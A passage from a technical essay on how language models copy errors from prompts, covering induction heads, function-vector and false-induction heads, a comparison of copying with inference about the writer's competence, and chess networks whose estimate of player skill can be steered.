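where $a_{i,j}$ is the share of its attention that the head at position $i$ gives to position $j$. In the sequence A B C D E A B C D E, $N$ is 5 and the second A is at position 6, so the first term is the attention that position 6 gives to position 2, which holds the first B. A perfect head scores 1. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) puts the score of a random head at about 0.011, and the best head in each of eight small open models scored between 0.869 and 0.978. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) counts any head above 0.3 as an induction head, which gives 13 to 15 of them in ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters.

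The score measures where a head attends, but not how the head changes the probability of the token there. Olsson and colleagues therefore also required an induction head to raise that probability. In their larger models, a few heads attended to the right place but lowered the token's probability.

Training a model as an assistant leaves its induction heads mostly intact. Bajaj and colleagues compared four base models of 7 to 9 billion parameters with their instruction-trained versions, and the average induction score changed by at most 0.04.

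### Copying a loop bound

Suppose the prompt contains a flawed function, and the model is partway through writing another:

```python
def count_vowels(s):
    total = 0
    for i in range(len(s) - 1):
        if s[i] in "aeiou":
            total += 1
    return total

def count_digits(s):
    total = 0
    for i in range(len(s)
```

The loop in the first function stops one character too early, so it never checks the last letter. The next token in the second function should be another closing bracket, which would make the loop cover the whole string. For simplicity, this example treats every name, number and symbol as one token.

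The current token is a closing bracket, and the prompt contains four earlier ones. A colon follows three of them, and a minus sign follows the one in `len(s) - 1`. A head that matched only the current token would spread its attention over all four and mostly promote the colon. A head that matched several preceding tokens would match `len(s)`, which appears only once earlier, and promote the minus sign. Olsson and colleagues often observed induction heads of this second kind. Once the model has written the minus sign, copying the token that followed the only earlier minus sign gives 1, which completes the error.

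Training also favors the correct bracket, since `range(len(s))` is very common in Python code. The error carries over only if the prompt influences the prediction more than training does. If the new function called its string `text`, the exact match would fail at one token, though some attention heads in larger models also match tokens with similar meanings. If the model began the loop with `for ch in s`, the loop would have no explicit bound, so this error could not occur.

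Real models choose between earlier matches in this way. Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025), in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, gave Qwen2.5-1.5B a passage that mentions the Alamo in San Antonio and the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco, then returns to the Alamo and breaks off after "San". An induction head in a late layer attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco", while one in an early layer attended about equally to both. In a separate test, the team ablated one head that passes information from each token to the next. The induction head in the following layer still attended to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token, but it almost lost the ability to pick the ones from the right context.

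This makes copying harder to distinguish from inference. An attention head that finds the right earlier passage is using information about which situation the text is in, and that situation is a kind of hidden cause. But matching words is enough to identify the situation, and these experiments did not require the model to represent how good the writer was.

### Evidence that induction heads do the copying

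Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models with up to 13 billion parameters. To estimate how well each model used earlier text, they measured how much better it predicted the 500th token than the 50th. In all models with more than one layer, this advantage jumped early in training, from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a unit of prediction error). Induction heads formed in the same period. Ablating these heads in small attention-only models removed almost all of the advantage. The team did not ablate heads in its largest models and described the evidence there as correlational.

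They also found a case where copying made predictions worse. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, "Dursley" follows "Mrs" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears for the first time. After the induction heads formed, the model became worse at predicting "Potter" there, because it gave "Dursley" a higher probability. Continuing the earlier pattern caused this error even though the passage itself contained no mistake.

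Later work shows why training produces these heads. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) trained 60 small models on generated text, varying how often tokens repeated and how reliably a repeated token was followed by the same token as before. When repeats made up a tenth of all tokens, heads formed if the same token followed at least 30% of the time, but not if it followed 10% or 20% of the time. Reliability mattered more than twice as much as frequency. In natural text, the amount of data needed before the heads appeared depended on the batch size and the length of the training passages. Model size, from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, made no significant difference. So a model learns to copy because repeated text helps predict what comes next, regardless of who wrote the text or how carefully.

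*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) describes the order in which the parts of an induction head form in a minimal two-layer network that learns to match items with labels. The network first learns to output whatever the second layer retrieves, then to search for the matching item, and last to mark each label with the item before it. The time needed to learn all three steps grows with the square of the number of item–label pairs. In natural text, Aoyama and colleagues found the opposite effect of length, with induction heads forming in fewer training steps when passages were longer. The two results are compatible because extra pairs in the artificial task are only distractions, whereas a longer natural passage contains more repetition to learn from.

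The strongest evidence that induction heads cause copying in pretrained language models comes from ablation. Saanum and colleagues built sequences by repeating short blocks of random tokens in shuffled order, so a model could predict tokens only from earlier ones in the sequence. When they ablated the induction heads, Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance accuracy. The 3-billion-parameter model stayed above chance but did much worse than before. Ablating the same number of other heads made little difference.

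Those sequences are designed so that copying works, and ordinary text gives a weaker signal. Bajaj and colleagues showed models a list of 500 common words in random order, then repeated the word from the middle. In most of the models, the word that had followed it the first time became the most likely next word, but its probability was low. With only the top-scoring induction head removed, it was 4.3% in the instruction-trained Mistral-7B and 0.4% in Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 0.2% if the model had divided its probability evenly among the 500 words. Removing 100 induction heads cut these figures to 1.4% and 0.02%. A single matching word therefore has a weak effect, and to copy a bug a model needs a longer match, several examples, or support from the statistics of the training text.

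Ablating only the heads with high induction scores can leave much of the copying intact. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), five such heads accounted for 60.8% of a model's ability to predict repeated random tokens, and removing the whole connected group they belonged to eliminated nearly all of it. So if a model keeps repeating errors after researchers ablate its best-scoring induction heads, copying may still be the cause. A drop in performance after removing a head may also come from general damage to its layer. In *Reading Without a Reader*, switching off the non-attention block in the same layer hurt copying at least about as much as removing the head.

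### How much current models copy

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and much of that working is copied from the prompt. In *Copy Less, Ground More*, Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured this copying in seven models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. They calculated the share of three-token runs in each model's reasoning that also appear in the prompt. The models solved arithmetic problems whose numbers were scattered through a long text of irrelevant descriptions.

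With prompts of about 8,000 tokens, the share ranged from 20.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 43.7% for Qwen3.5-9B. At 64,000 tokens, it had risen to 29.7% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 41.5% to 70.8% for Qwen-3.5-Plus. Short runs can match by accident, so the team also counted runs of ten tokens. At the longest prompt length, 52.7% of the ten-token runs in Qwen3.5-9B's reasoning came from the prompt.

Answers with more copying were more often wrong. DeepSeek-V3.2 got 55–64% of the long problems right when fewer than 40% of its ten-token runs were copies, but accuracy fell to 11% and then to zero as the share rose further. A model may copy more because it is already failing to solve the problem, so the correlation alone does not show that copying causes the errors. The same team got better evidence from a training experiment that rewarded models for repeating the relevant parts of the prompt and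 penalised them for repeating the rest. Compared with training on correct answers alone, this lowered copying on one test from 35.7% to 27.0% and raised the average score over four tests from 80.2 to 82.3 in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, one of the three models they trained.

These figures show that literal copying is still common in capable models, but they don't measure whether models match the quality of a weak prompt. The prompts were long and cluttered but contained no mistakes to imitate, and copying a relevant number is often a sensible step. The lower accuracy came from repeating irrelevant text.

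### What copying predicts

If exact copying explains why flawed prompts lead to flawed output, the same error should recur where the new text resembles the old, as the off-by-one bound did. *France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026) supports the point about resemblance, since the induction heads in Llama-2-7B responded most strongly when the later phrase had the same form as the earlier one. The effect should also increase with the length of the prompt. In the models studied in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), ablating induction heads harmed predictions more the later they came in the text.

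If copying explains the effect, errors in the prompt should do no harm when they can't apply to the new task. For example, a model can't copy an off-by-one loop bound into a task that has no loop.

### The strongest surface account

The surface continuation explanation is stronger if it doesn't require the model's errors to match anything in the prompt. Untidy code and faulty code occur together in the training text, because hurried or inexperienced people tend to write both. A model could learn thousands of such associations, for example that missing comments make an unhandled empty list more likely, or that inconsistent names make a mixed-up variable more likely. A careless file would then lead the model to make errors that appear nowhere in the file, without the model inferring anything about the writer.

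A little algebra shows how close this comes to author inference. Let $f_j$ be 1 if the prompt contains warning sign $j$ and 0 otherwise, and let $e_k$ be the resulting increase in the log-odds of an error of kind $k$. As a simplification, suppose that the effects of the signs add up. Under the surface account,

$$e_k = \sum_j W_{kj} f_j,$$

with a separately learned weight $W_{kj}$ for each pair of sign and error. Under author inference, all the evidence passes through a single number $s$, the competence estimate (higher for a weaker writer here):

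$$s = \sum_j w_j f_j, \qquad e_k = v_k\, s.$$

Author inference is a special case of the surface account in which every weight is a product, $W_{kj} = v_k w_j$. With 20 signs and 10 kinds of error, the surface account has 200 weights to learn and author inference has 30.

If signs and errors go together in the training text only because the same people produce both, the 200 learned weights will be close to those products anyway. Both accounts then predict the same output for any combination that is common in training, including a new kind of bug after careless code. The Codex result, and the result of any experiment limited to ordinary code, would be the same under either account.

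As with the memorised table of bug counts, the two accounts make different predictions about cases that were rare in training. Few documents contain a run of wrong historical dates followed by arithmetic from the same person, so on the surface account the model would have learned almost no link between them, whereas an estimate of the writer's competence would apply to both. The predictions also differ when the prompt gives an innocent explanation for an apparent sign of low skill. If a note says that a conversion tool scrambled a file's layout, a model that estimates the writer's skill should disregard the layout, while one that relies on learned pairs would still react to it, unless such notes were common in its training text.

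| What the prompt contains | Exact copying | Learned pairs of signs and errors | Author inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bug, then similar code to write | Same bug more likely | Same bug more likely | Same bug more likely |
| Bugs that the new coding task gives no chance to repeat | No effect | Other bugs more likely | Other bugs more likely |
| Wrong historical dates, then arithmetic | No effect | Little or no effect | More wrong answers |
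| Messy layout blamed on a conversion tool, then code to write | No new bugs | More bugs | Little effect |

The table assumes that the learned pairs are specific. A large enough model could learn pairs so general, such as one between any kind of mistake and any kind of later mistake, that its output would match author inference in every row. Such a pair would in effect be an estimate of the writer's competence. Steering that estimate should change many unrelated kinds of error together, whereas changing one specific pair should affect only a few.

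## Attention heads that copy meanings, rules and wrong labels

Token copying and author inference are two ends of a scale, and researchers have found attention heads that work between them. Suppose a prompt contains two wrong sums, 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5, followed by a new question. The mistakes can affect the answer at any of four points on this scale.

| Grade | What the model takes from the prompt | New question | Wrong answer that becomes more likely |
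|---|---|---|---|
| Token copied | The characters that followed an earlier match | 2 + 2 = | 5 |
| Meaning copied | An idea, whatever its wording | Two plus two is | five |
| Rule applied | Add one to the true sum | 3 + 3 = | 7 |
| Property of the writer inferred | The writer gets things wrong | The capital of Australia is | Sydney |

Each question tests for one grade and excludes the one above it. Token copying needs a matching string, and nothing in the prompt matches "Two plus two is". The prompt doesn't contain the number 7 in any form, so copying meanings can't produce it. The rule of adding one doesn't apply to capital cities, so if wrong sums make "Sydney" more likely, the model has picked up something more general than the rule or, less plausibly, has learned a specific link between wrong sums and wrong facts.

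### Copying words and their meanings

An ordinary induction head copies one token at a time, but many words take several tokens. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that copy whole words. They gave a model a run of random tokens followed by a word such as "waxwing" (tokenized as "w", "ax", "wing"), then the same run again. They took one head's output at the end of the second run and inserted it at the same point in a prompt whose first half held unrelated tokens. If this made "ax" more likely as the token after next, the head was probably carrying the whole word. They call these concept induction heads. To find token induction heads, they replaced the word with random tokens and measured only the effect on the next token.

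The two searches found mostly different heads. When a model is about to copy "windowpane", its token heads attend to the next token to be copied, "window", while its concept heads attend to the last token of the word, where models tend to represent the meaning of the whole word.

To test what each kind does, the team showed models a list of ten words and had them produce a matching list, such as their translations. They then ablated heads by replacing each head's output with an average over ordinary text. Without its top token heads, Llama-2-7B could no longer copy lists of random tokens, but it could still translate and give synonyms or antonyms. Without its top concept heads, it did much worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms but could still copy random tokens. It could copy English words without either set. Three other models of similar size behaved similarly, though the results for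 removing token heads from Pythia-6.9B were less clear.

Models without token heads paraphrase. After the team ablated 32 token heads in Llama-2-7B, the model changed "comments to his lines" to "comments on his lines" when copying a sentence, and moved other phrases around. Llama-3-8B turned a Python loop that collects every second item of a list into a list comprehension, a more compact equivalent.

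The Python example suggests how a model might copy a bug from a weak prompt. An off-by-one bound might reappear in a function with different variable names and a different kind of loop, because the model copied the idea of stopping one item early. This is an extrapolation, since Feucht and colleagues measured words and names rather than bugs, but it means that different-looking code doesn't by itself rule out copying.

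### Heads that carry a task

Translating a word requires both its meaning and the target language, and different heads supply them. When Feucht and colleagues moved the outputs of 80 concept heads from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt into a Japanese-to-Chinese one, Llama-2-7B produced the Spanish prompt's word in Chinese. When they moved the outputs of function-vector heads from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one, it produced the German prompt's word in English. The combined output of function-vector heads, called the function vector, is a compact representation of the task that the examples demonstrate, and adding it to a prompt without useful examples can make the model perform that task.

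In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To score a head as a function-vector head, they averaged its output over prompts with ten correct examples of a task, inserted that average into prompts with shuffled example answers, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer increased. They compared the top 2% of heads on this score with the top 2% on the induction score. The two sets had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. But in most models the function-vector heads still ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction.

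This correlation had misled earlier researchers. Ablating the top induction heads lowered accuracy on tasks learned from examples more than ablating random heads did. But when Yin and Steinhardt left the top function-vector heads in place, ablating induction heads in models with more than a billion parameters lowered accuracy only about as much as ablating random heads. Ablating function-vector heads while leaving the top induction heads in place still lowered accuracy substantially. The difference grew with model size, and in the smallest model the two kinds of heads mattered about equally.

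Olsson and colleagues' evidence for induction heads used a different measure, how much better a model predicts the 500th token than the 50th. On that measure, Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the difference shrank as models grew. The two results are compatible because long documents often repeat themselves, so copying helps predict their text, whereas following ten examples of a task usually requires more than copying.

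In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around training step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads started out as induction heads, and none changed the other way. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that the simpler induction mechanism helps the model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism.

However, a model seems able to learn tasks from examples without learning to copy well. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained a billion-parameter model but excluded from its training objective every token it could have predicted by copying, 31.7% of the total. Its accuracy at repeating random tokens dropped by 66%. On 34 tasks that require coming up with an answer, such as naming a country's capital, it averaged 19.5%, against 20.6% for a normally trained model. Some of those tasks have few possible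 answers, so the right one often appeared among the examples. When the team kept it out, the model trained against copying did better, with 22.1% against 15.1%.

Keeping the right answer out of the examples is also a good way to tell copying from applying a rule. *Mechanism of Task-oriented Information Removal in In-context Learning* (2025) applies this to labels, arguing that a model relying only on induction heads would fail whenever the correct label was missing from the examples.

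Function vectors are a poor candidate for a model's estimate of the writer's competence, because that estimate would have to apply across topics and formats. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) found that in Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors grouped more by question format than by the concept being tested. A different set of heads tracked the concept across formats. So the heads that most affect a model's answers may not carry the most general information.

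### The study of false demonstrations

*Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) is the best-known attempt to find the heads responsible for repeating mistakes, and it predates most of this work. Halawi and colleagues started from the observation that inexperienced programmers get worse code out of Codex. They conjectured that a model given bad examples still works out the right answer internally and then outputs a wrong one.

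They tested this on 14 text-classification datasets, covering sentiment, hate speech, paraphrase, logical inference and topic. Each prompt held up to 40 examples, labelled either all correctly or all wrongly. The wrong labels followed a fixed rotation, so every business story might be labelled science and every science story world news. They sampled 1,000 such prompts for each model and dataset.

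For GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, accuracy after 40 examples was 28 percentage points lower with rotated labels than with correct ones. It was 15 points lower with random labels and 12 points lower with a mix of half correct and half rotated labels. On datasets with more than two labels, GPT-J became about twice as likely to choose the rotated label as it had been with no examples, so it was adopting the wrong labels and not just making more random errors.

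The team used the logit lens to see where in the network this happened. This method applies the model's final decoding step to the activations of an earlier layer, which shows what the model would answer if it stopped there. In the early layers, accuracy was similar for correct and mislabelled prompts. At a critical layer the two diverged, and accuracy on mislabelled prompts fell from then on. In GPT-J, they diverged between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. On all but one dataset, stopping after 16 layers gave better answers to mislabelled prompts than running the full model. Halawi and colleagues call this overthinking.

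They then switched off the attention heads in the late layers and left the rest of those layers running. The figures are average percentages of correct answers, adjusted for each model's bias towards particular labels.

| Model (parameters) | Mislabelled, full model | Mislabelled, late heads off | Correct labels, full model | Correct labels, late heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | 42.0 | 46.1 | 54.2 | 54.1 |
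| GPT-J (6 billion) | 37.4 | 47.6 | 65.5 | 64.5 |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 45.2 | 44.4 | 61.7 | 60.9 |

In GPT-J, the change recovered ten points on mislabelled prompts and lost one on correctly labelled ones. Switching off the other parts of the late layers barely helped (38.0%). But switching off the late heads did not help GPT-NeoX, the largest of the three models, so the GPT-J result may not hold for larger models.

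The team next searched for false induction heads, which they define as heads that attend to the labels of earlier examples, especially labels that followed items of the same class as the new one, and make those labels more likely. They used a toy task in which each object gets the label plant, sport or animal. If the prompt labels "tomato", "garlic" and "kale" as "sport" and then gives "beet", such a head attends to the "sport" labels after those three vegetables. It matches on meaning but copies a token, so it combines the first two grades.

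Ablating the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J narrowed the gap between correct and mislabelled prompts by an average of 38.9% over the 14 datasets, with a small loss on correct prompts. Ablating five random heads made little difference. The team chose the heads using only the toy task, so the heads evidently do something that applies beyond it. On the toy task, they also raised the wrong label's score by 6.5 units more than the right label's, compared with an average of −0.04 for random sets of five heads.

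Later measurements are consistent with this. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) traced how models with 3–4 billion parameters learn to label sentences with invented words. About twenty middle-layer heads attach the class of each example sentence to the label after it. About ninety later heads find the labels whose class matches the new sentence and copy them. When the labels were real words with their meanings swapped, the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters) gave roughly equal probability to the label that fit the words' meaning and the label that followed the examples. The 8-billion-parameter model followed the misleading examples more closely, giving their label about 2.9 times the probability of the other.

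### What the remaining gap leaves open

Switching off five heads in GPT-J cut the gap by 38.9%. Switching off every late head did little better, reducing it from 28.1 to 16.9 points in the table, or by 40%. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the first is an average of the reductions on individual datasets.

As in the Codex experiment, part of the gap probably comes from correct examples helping rather than wrong ones hurting.

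Redundancy among heads could explain some of the rest. Gao and Gao found that no single head directly adds more than 0.2 nats to a label's score, so an answer that wins by 1.3 nats needs at least seven heads. When the strongest few heads in a group are removed, the others can still perform the task, as *The Communication Map of a Transformer* found for ordinary induction. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, saw an extreme case when a small model was given examples that all had the same misleading label. Inserting the outputs of four heads from a prompt with correct labels restored 87.6% of the right answer's lost probability, but switching off the heads that most promoted the wrong label didn't reduce the effect. Halawi and colleagues pointed out that setting a head to zero can push the model into an unusual state and so lower its performance for reasons unrelated to copying.

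None of this rules out author inference. Halawi and colleagues suggested that the effects of correct and wrong examples diverge at the critical layer because the model hasn't encoded whether each example is correct until then. If so, the model would have a record of how often the examples are wrong, which is part of what it needs to estimate the writer's competence. They didn't test this directly, and the heads they found need only the class of each item and its label. A more basic limit is that the experiment included no mistakes that the model couldn't repeat on the new question.

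A rotated label is not clearly a mistake either, since the examples may imply a request to relabel. Halawi and colleagues thought this did not fully explain their results. In one dataset, stopping the model at an earlier layer gave better than chance accuracy on mislabelled prompts when the labels were "Positive" and "Negative", but not when they were replaced with "A" and "B". The correct answers at the earlier layer came from what the model already knew about the words.

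### Rules that produce new wrong answers

A model can also learn the rule behind a series of errors and use it to make an error that isn't in the prompt. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) gave six models sums whose answers were all one too high. All six learned to add one, and Llama-3-8B and Phi-4 did so almost perfectly after eight examples. The researchers excluded test sums whose wrong answer already appeared in the prompt, so the models couldn't have copied it.

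In Gemma-2-9B, they traced the extra one to three groups of heads:

1. At each example's answer, heads that attend to the previous token register the difference between the expected sum and the one given.
2. At the new sum, what the team calls function induction heads retrieve that difference and add it to the answer.
3. Heads in the last two layers appear to combine the results into the final output.

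The arrangement works like an ordinary induction head, except that it carries an operation instead of a token. Each function induction head supplies a piece of the operation. For an input x, one head promotes x + 1, another suppresses x − 1, and another promotes every digit above x. With 16 examples, the model gave the off-by-one answer for 86% of the sums. After the team replaced the outputs of six function induction heads with those from a prompt of ordinary sums, the model gave the true sum every time.

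This offers another possible explanation for overthinking. To answer 7 for 3 + 3, a model first has to work out that the sum is 6, so the correct answer appears in its middle layers as an intermediate step. Ye and colleagues suggest that the model in Halawi and colleagues' experiment also works in two steps, first classifying the text and then changing the label.

They also found that disabling the same six heads lowered accuracy on a letter-shifting cipher, multiple-choice questions with shifted answer letters, and addition in base 8. Switching off false induction heads to make a model more truthful could therefore damage useful abilities. The heads don't implement base 8 properly, though. When the model had to correct both digits of a base-10 answer, it left both unchanged in 68 of 100 cases, as if it had learned to make a small adjustment but not when to make it.

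Bugs in a prompt may work the same way. If three functions each skip the last item, a model could learn the rule "stop one short" and repeat the mistake in a new loop over files. That rule alone wouldn't lead it to omit a check for empty input.

Good predictions also don't show that a model has found the underlying rule. In *Beyond Prediction*, Liu, Wan and Liu (2026) tested four assistant models with 24 to 72 billion parameters on 48 artificial rules. Each item had seven or eight attributes, set to low, medium or high, and a few of them decided its label. For example, a rule might require two particular attributes to be high. The models saw 100 or 200 labelled items, enough to identify the rule uniquely.

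The models labelled new items with 67–83% accuracy. When they had to state the rule and researchers applied it, accuracy was 50–63%, where 50% is chance. No stated rule listed exactly the right attributes. The models named about seven on average, nearly all those available. They recovered most of the simpler rules when told both which attributes were relevant and which levels counted. After training on the task, a much smaller model stated the rules correctly 97% of the time, so the gap isn't fixed.

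Liu and colleagues tested rules about objects, but their result suggests that a model may also respond to the errors in a prompt without being able to describe their pattern. Asking a model how competent the writer seems is therefore a weak test of whether it uses an estimate of the writer's competence. The high prediction accuracy could also have come from comparing each new item with similar examples, which requires no rule.

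### Why the Bayesian and circuit descriptions can both be true

The Bayesian formula for weighing kinds of writer describes what a model should output given the evidence, while a circuit describes the parts that produce the output. The two descriptions can agree exactly, as in the example of a single attention head.

Suppose a head gives weight $e^m$ to each label that followed an item of the same class as the new one, and almost none to the other labels. It also gives weight $e^z$ to the first position in the prompt, which holds nothing useful. An attention head's weights must add up to one, so each is divided by the total. If there are $n$ matching examples and $n_k$ of them carry label $k$, the head's attention to that label is

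$$A_k = \frac{n_k e^m}{n e^m + e^z} = \frac{n_k}{n + c}, \qquad c = e^{z-m}.$$

Now take an ideal Bayesian predictor whose prior expectation for label $k$ is $\pi_k$, and whose confidence in that prior is worth $c$ examples. Its prediction is

$$P(k) = \frac{n_k + c\,\pi_k}{n + c} = A_k + \frac{c}{n+c}\,\pi_k.$$

The head supplies the first term by copying labels, and nothing in it represents a person. The share of attention on the first position, $c/(n+c)$, equals the weight that the predictor should give to its prior. If $c = 2$ and six matching examples all carry the wrong label, that label gets 0.75 from the examples plus a quarter of its prior probability.

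Real heads only approximate this, partly because they add to the logarithms of probabilities. But Gao and Gao found that the copying heads' attention in two models followed a law of this form, including the unused attention at the start of the prompt. Constants fitted to prompts with twelve examples also predicted the heads' behaviour on prompts with one example per class. The law failed on longer prompts, where a roughly fixed amount of attention was divided among more matching examples.

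Liu argues that this kind of copying counts against the Bayesian account. In the fixation experiments, six models saw eight descriptions all labeled "cat" and then a description of a dog, and answered correctly at most 12% of the time. When the labels were a mixture of nonsense words, the models put 42–67% of their probability on those words and less than 0.2% on "dog". In Llama-3.2-1B, the logit lens showed the correct answer in the middle layers almost every time, after which the later layers overrode it. Liu objects that no Bayesian calculation would work out the right answer and then discard it.

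That objection is too strong. Bayes' rule constrains a network's final prediction but not the order of the steps that produce it. The network may compute the true class as a step toward an answer that fits the examples, as in the off-by-one sums. A careful reader who saw eight nonsense labels in a row would also expect a ninth. But the results count against a narrower Bayesian model that considers only the meaningful tasks found in training text, since nonsense labels fit none of those tasks.

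## Chess models that estimate the players' strength

Author inference needs a number that stands for how good the writer is. For most text nobody can say what the true number would be, but in chess it comes with the data. Each player has an Elo rating, calculated from results against other rated players, and *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) gives the normal range as 500 for beginners to 3000 for top professionals. A player rated $d$ points above an opponent should on average score

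$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}},$$

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half, so a lead of 200 points is worth about 76%. Engines can also grade every single move by how much it worsens the player's position, usually in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn).

A written chess game is a string of characters, so a network can learn to predict it exactly as a language model learns to predict prose. Researchers can then check whether the model's internal estimate of a player's strength agrees with the player's rating, and whether changing that estimate makes the moves better or worse.

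### Karvonen's skill probe and skill vector

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two small networks on 16 million games from the online chess site Lichess, one with 8 layers and 25 million parameters and the other with 16 layers and 50 million. The networks had to predict the next character in a game's moves, written in standard notation ("1.e4 e5 2.Nf3"). The input did not include the rules, the position on the board or the players' ratings. The larger network still made legal moves 99.8% of the time. It was not copying games from the training data, since all 100 games in a random sample had departed from that data by the tenth turn.

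To test whether the network estimated the players' strength, Karvonen trained linear probes on its activations between turns 25 and 35. The first probe predicted White's exact rating with an average error of 150 points, but a probe on an untrained network with random weights was off by only 215. Most of the games were between players rated 1550 to 1900, so guessing the middle of the range was rarely far wrong. Karvonen then set an easier but more telling task, sorting players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050. The probe on the trained 16-layer network got 90.5% right, against 69.3% for the untrained one.

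The untrained network does so well because even random weights produce activations that depend on the text, and weak games differ from strong ones in ways that a probe can detect directly. The extra 21 points come from what the network learned in training, but they don't show that it uses an estimate of strength. A simple classifier that read only the moves might also have closed some of the gap, as happened with the probes for users' education and age. The probe did best at the last layer, whereas probes for the position of the pieces did best earlier. Karvonen hypothesizes that the network computes the board position and some candidate moves while separately estimating the players' strength, and that this estimate then influences which move it outputs.

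Testing that required an intervention. Karvonen averaged the activations over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak ones, again between turns 25 and 35, and subtracted one average from the other:

$$v = \bar h_{\text{strong}} - \bar h_{\text{weak}}.$$

Adding a small multiple of this skill vector $v$ to the activations at every character should make the network predict stronger players, and subtracting it should make it predict weaker ones. Each version then played 5,000 games against the leading chess engine Stockfish at its lowest level, which is rated roughly 1300. In half of the tests the games began normally, and in the other half the first 20 moves were random. The figures are win percentages, with draws counted as half a win.

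| Network and start | No vector | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6 | 54.8 | 5.5 |
| 16 layers, random start | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |
| 8 layers, random start | 15.7 | 31.3 | 3.6 |

Subtracting the vector made the network's results on normal boards much worse. On its own this is weak evidence, because almost any interference can make a network play badly, although Karvonen only accepted settings at which at least 98% of moves stayed legal. Interference is less likely to make a network play better by accident. The vector came from the middle of games but worked throughout, which suggests that the network uses the same quantity at every stage.

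### Random openings as a weak prompt

The games with random openings are the closest thing in chess to a weak prompt. The network has to continue a record containing moves that no sensible player would make, and its win rate drops from 69.6% to 16.7%, although the rest of the task is unchanged. Literal copying explains little of this drop, because repeating an earlier move character for character would usually be illegal or pointless once the pieces have moved.

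Karvonen reasons that a game beginning with 20 random moves was probably not played by experts, so a good predictor should expect more bad moves. The skill probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 such games as weak. In a blog post on the same work, *Manipulating Chess-GPT’s World Model*, Karvonen compares this with GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, which answered nonsense questions with more nonsense but could express doubt when the prompt told it to "be real".

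Adding the vector brought the win rate back up to 43.2%, which is the most important result in the table. The vector was made from ordinary games and carries no information about the odd positions, so the network must already have been able to play them better. This is much stronger evidence than there was for Codex, where the claim that the model could have done better on the same prompt rested on its results with a different prompt.

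Random openings may give either side a large advantage before play begins, but that alone would pull the score towards 50%, not down to 16.7%.

### Unfamiliar positions

The main rival explanation is that the network plays random positions badly because its training data contained nothing like them. There is good evidence that this happens to other models. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, gave general-purpose models a position and asked for the best move, without showing them the moves that led to it. In well-known opening positions, Gemini 3 Flash lost an average of 14 centipawns per move. In positions reached by 20 random moves (ten by each side), it lost 207. Claude Opus 4.6's average loss rose from 35 to 434. Both models ran at their lowest reasoning settings.

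Gemini made illegal moves in 0.2% of the familiar positions and 8.2% of the random ones. The study counted each illegal move as a loss of 1,000 centipawns, so those in the random positions account for about 82 of the 207 centipawns. Imitating a weak player can't explain them, because chess sites don't let players make illegal moves. The cause of the rest of the loss is less clear. Random positions may be more difficult to play, as Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge, and a model could in principle infer from a strange board alone that the players are bad.

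A model trained only on strong moves has no weak players to imitate, but it can still play worse in unfamiliar positions. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a 270-million-parameter network to output the move that the chess engine Stockfish ranked first. They removed from the training data every position with an unusual set of pieces, such as those where one side has two bishops on squares of the same colour. The network chose Stockfish's first choice 56.3% of the time on ordinary test positions and 30.6% on the two-bishop positions, where 97.6% of its moves were still legal. A smaller engine-trained model in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) dropped from a rating of 2054 to 1539 when it played a version of chess with a shuffled starting line-up.

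So unfamiliar positions can lower a model's accuracy a lot even when there is no writer to infer. But the size of the drop depends on the measure. Many of the two-bishop positions come from late in the game, when several moves may win equally well and matching Stockfish's first choice is partly luck. On puzzles with only one good move, Mészáros and colleagues' network found the first move 70.5% of the time in familiar positions and 67.7% in unfamiliar ones.

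In Karvonen's experiment, unfamiliarity can't be the whole story, given what the vector recovered. It could be about half of it. The random opening cost the larger network 52.9 points of win rate, and the vector restored 26.5. Karvonen's blog post says as much, and adds that there is no telling whether the other half is a real inability to play such positions or only the crudeness of the method. (Too small a multiple of the vector does nothing, and too large a one makes the network print random characters.)

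### Does the vector just improve play?

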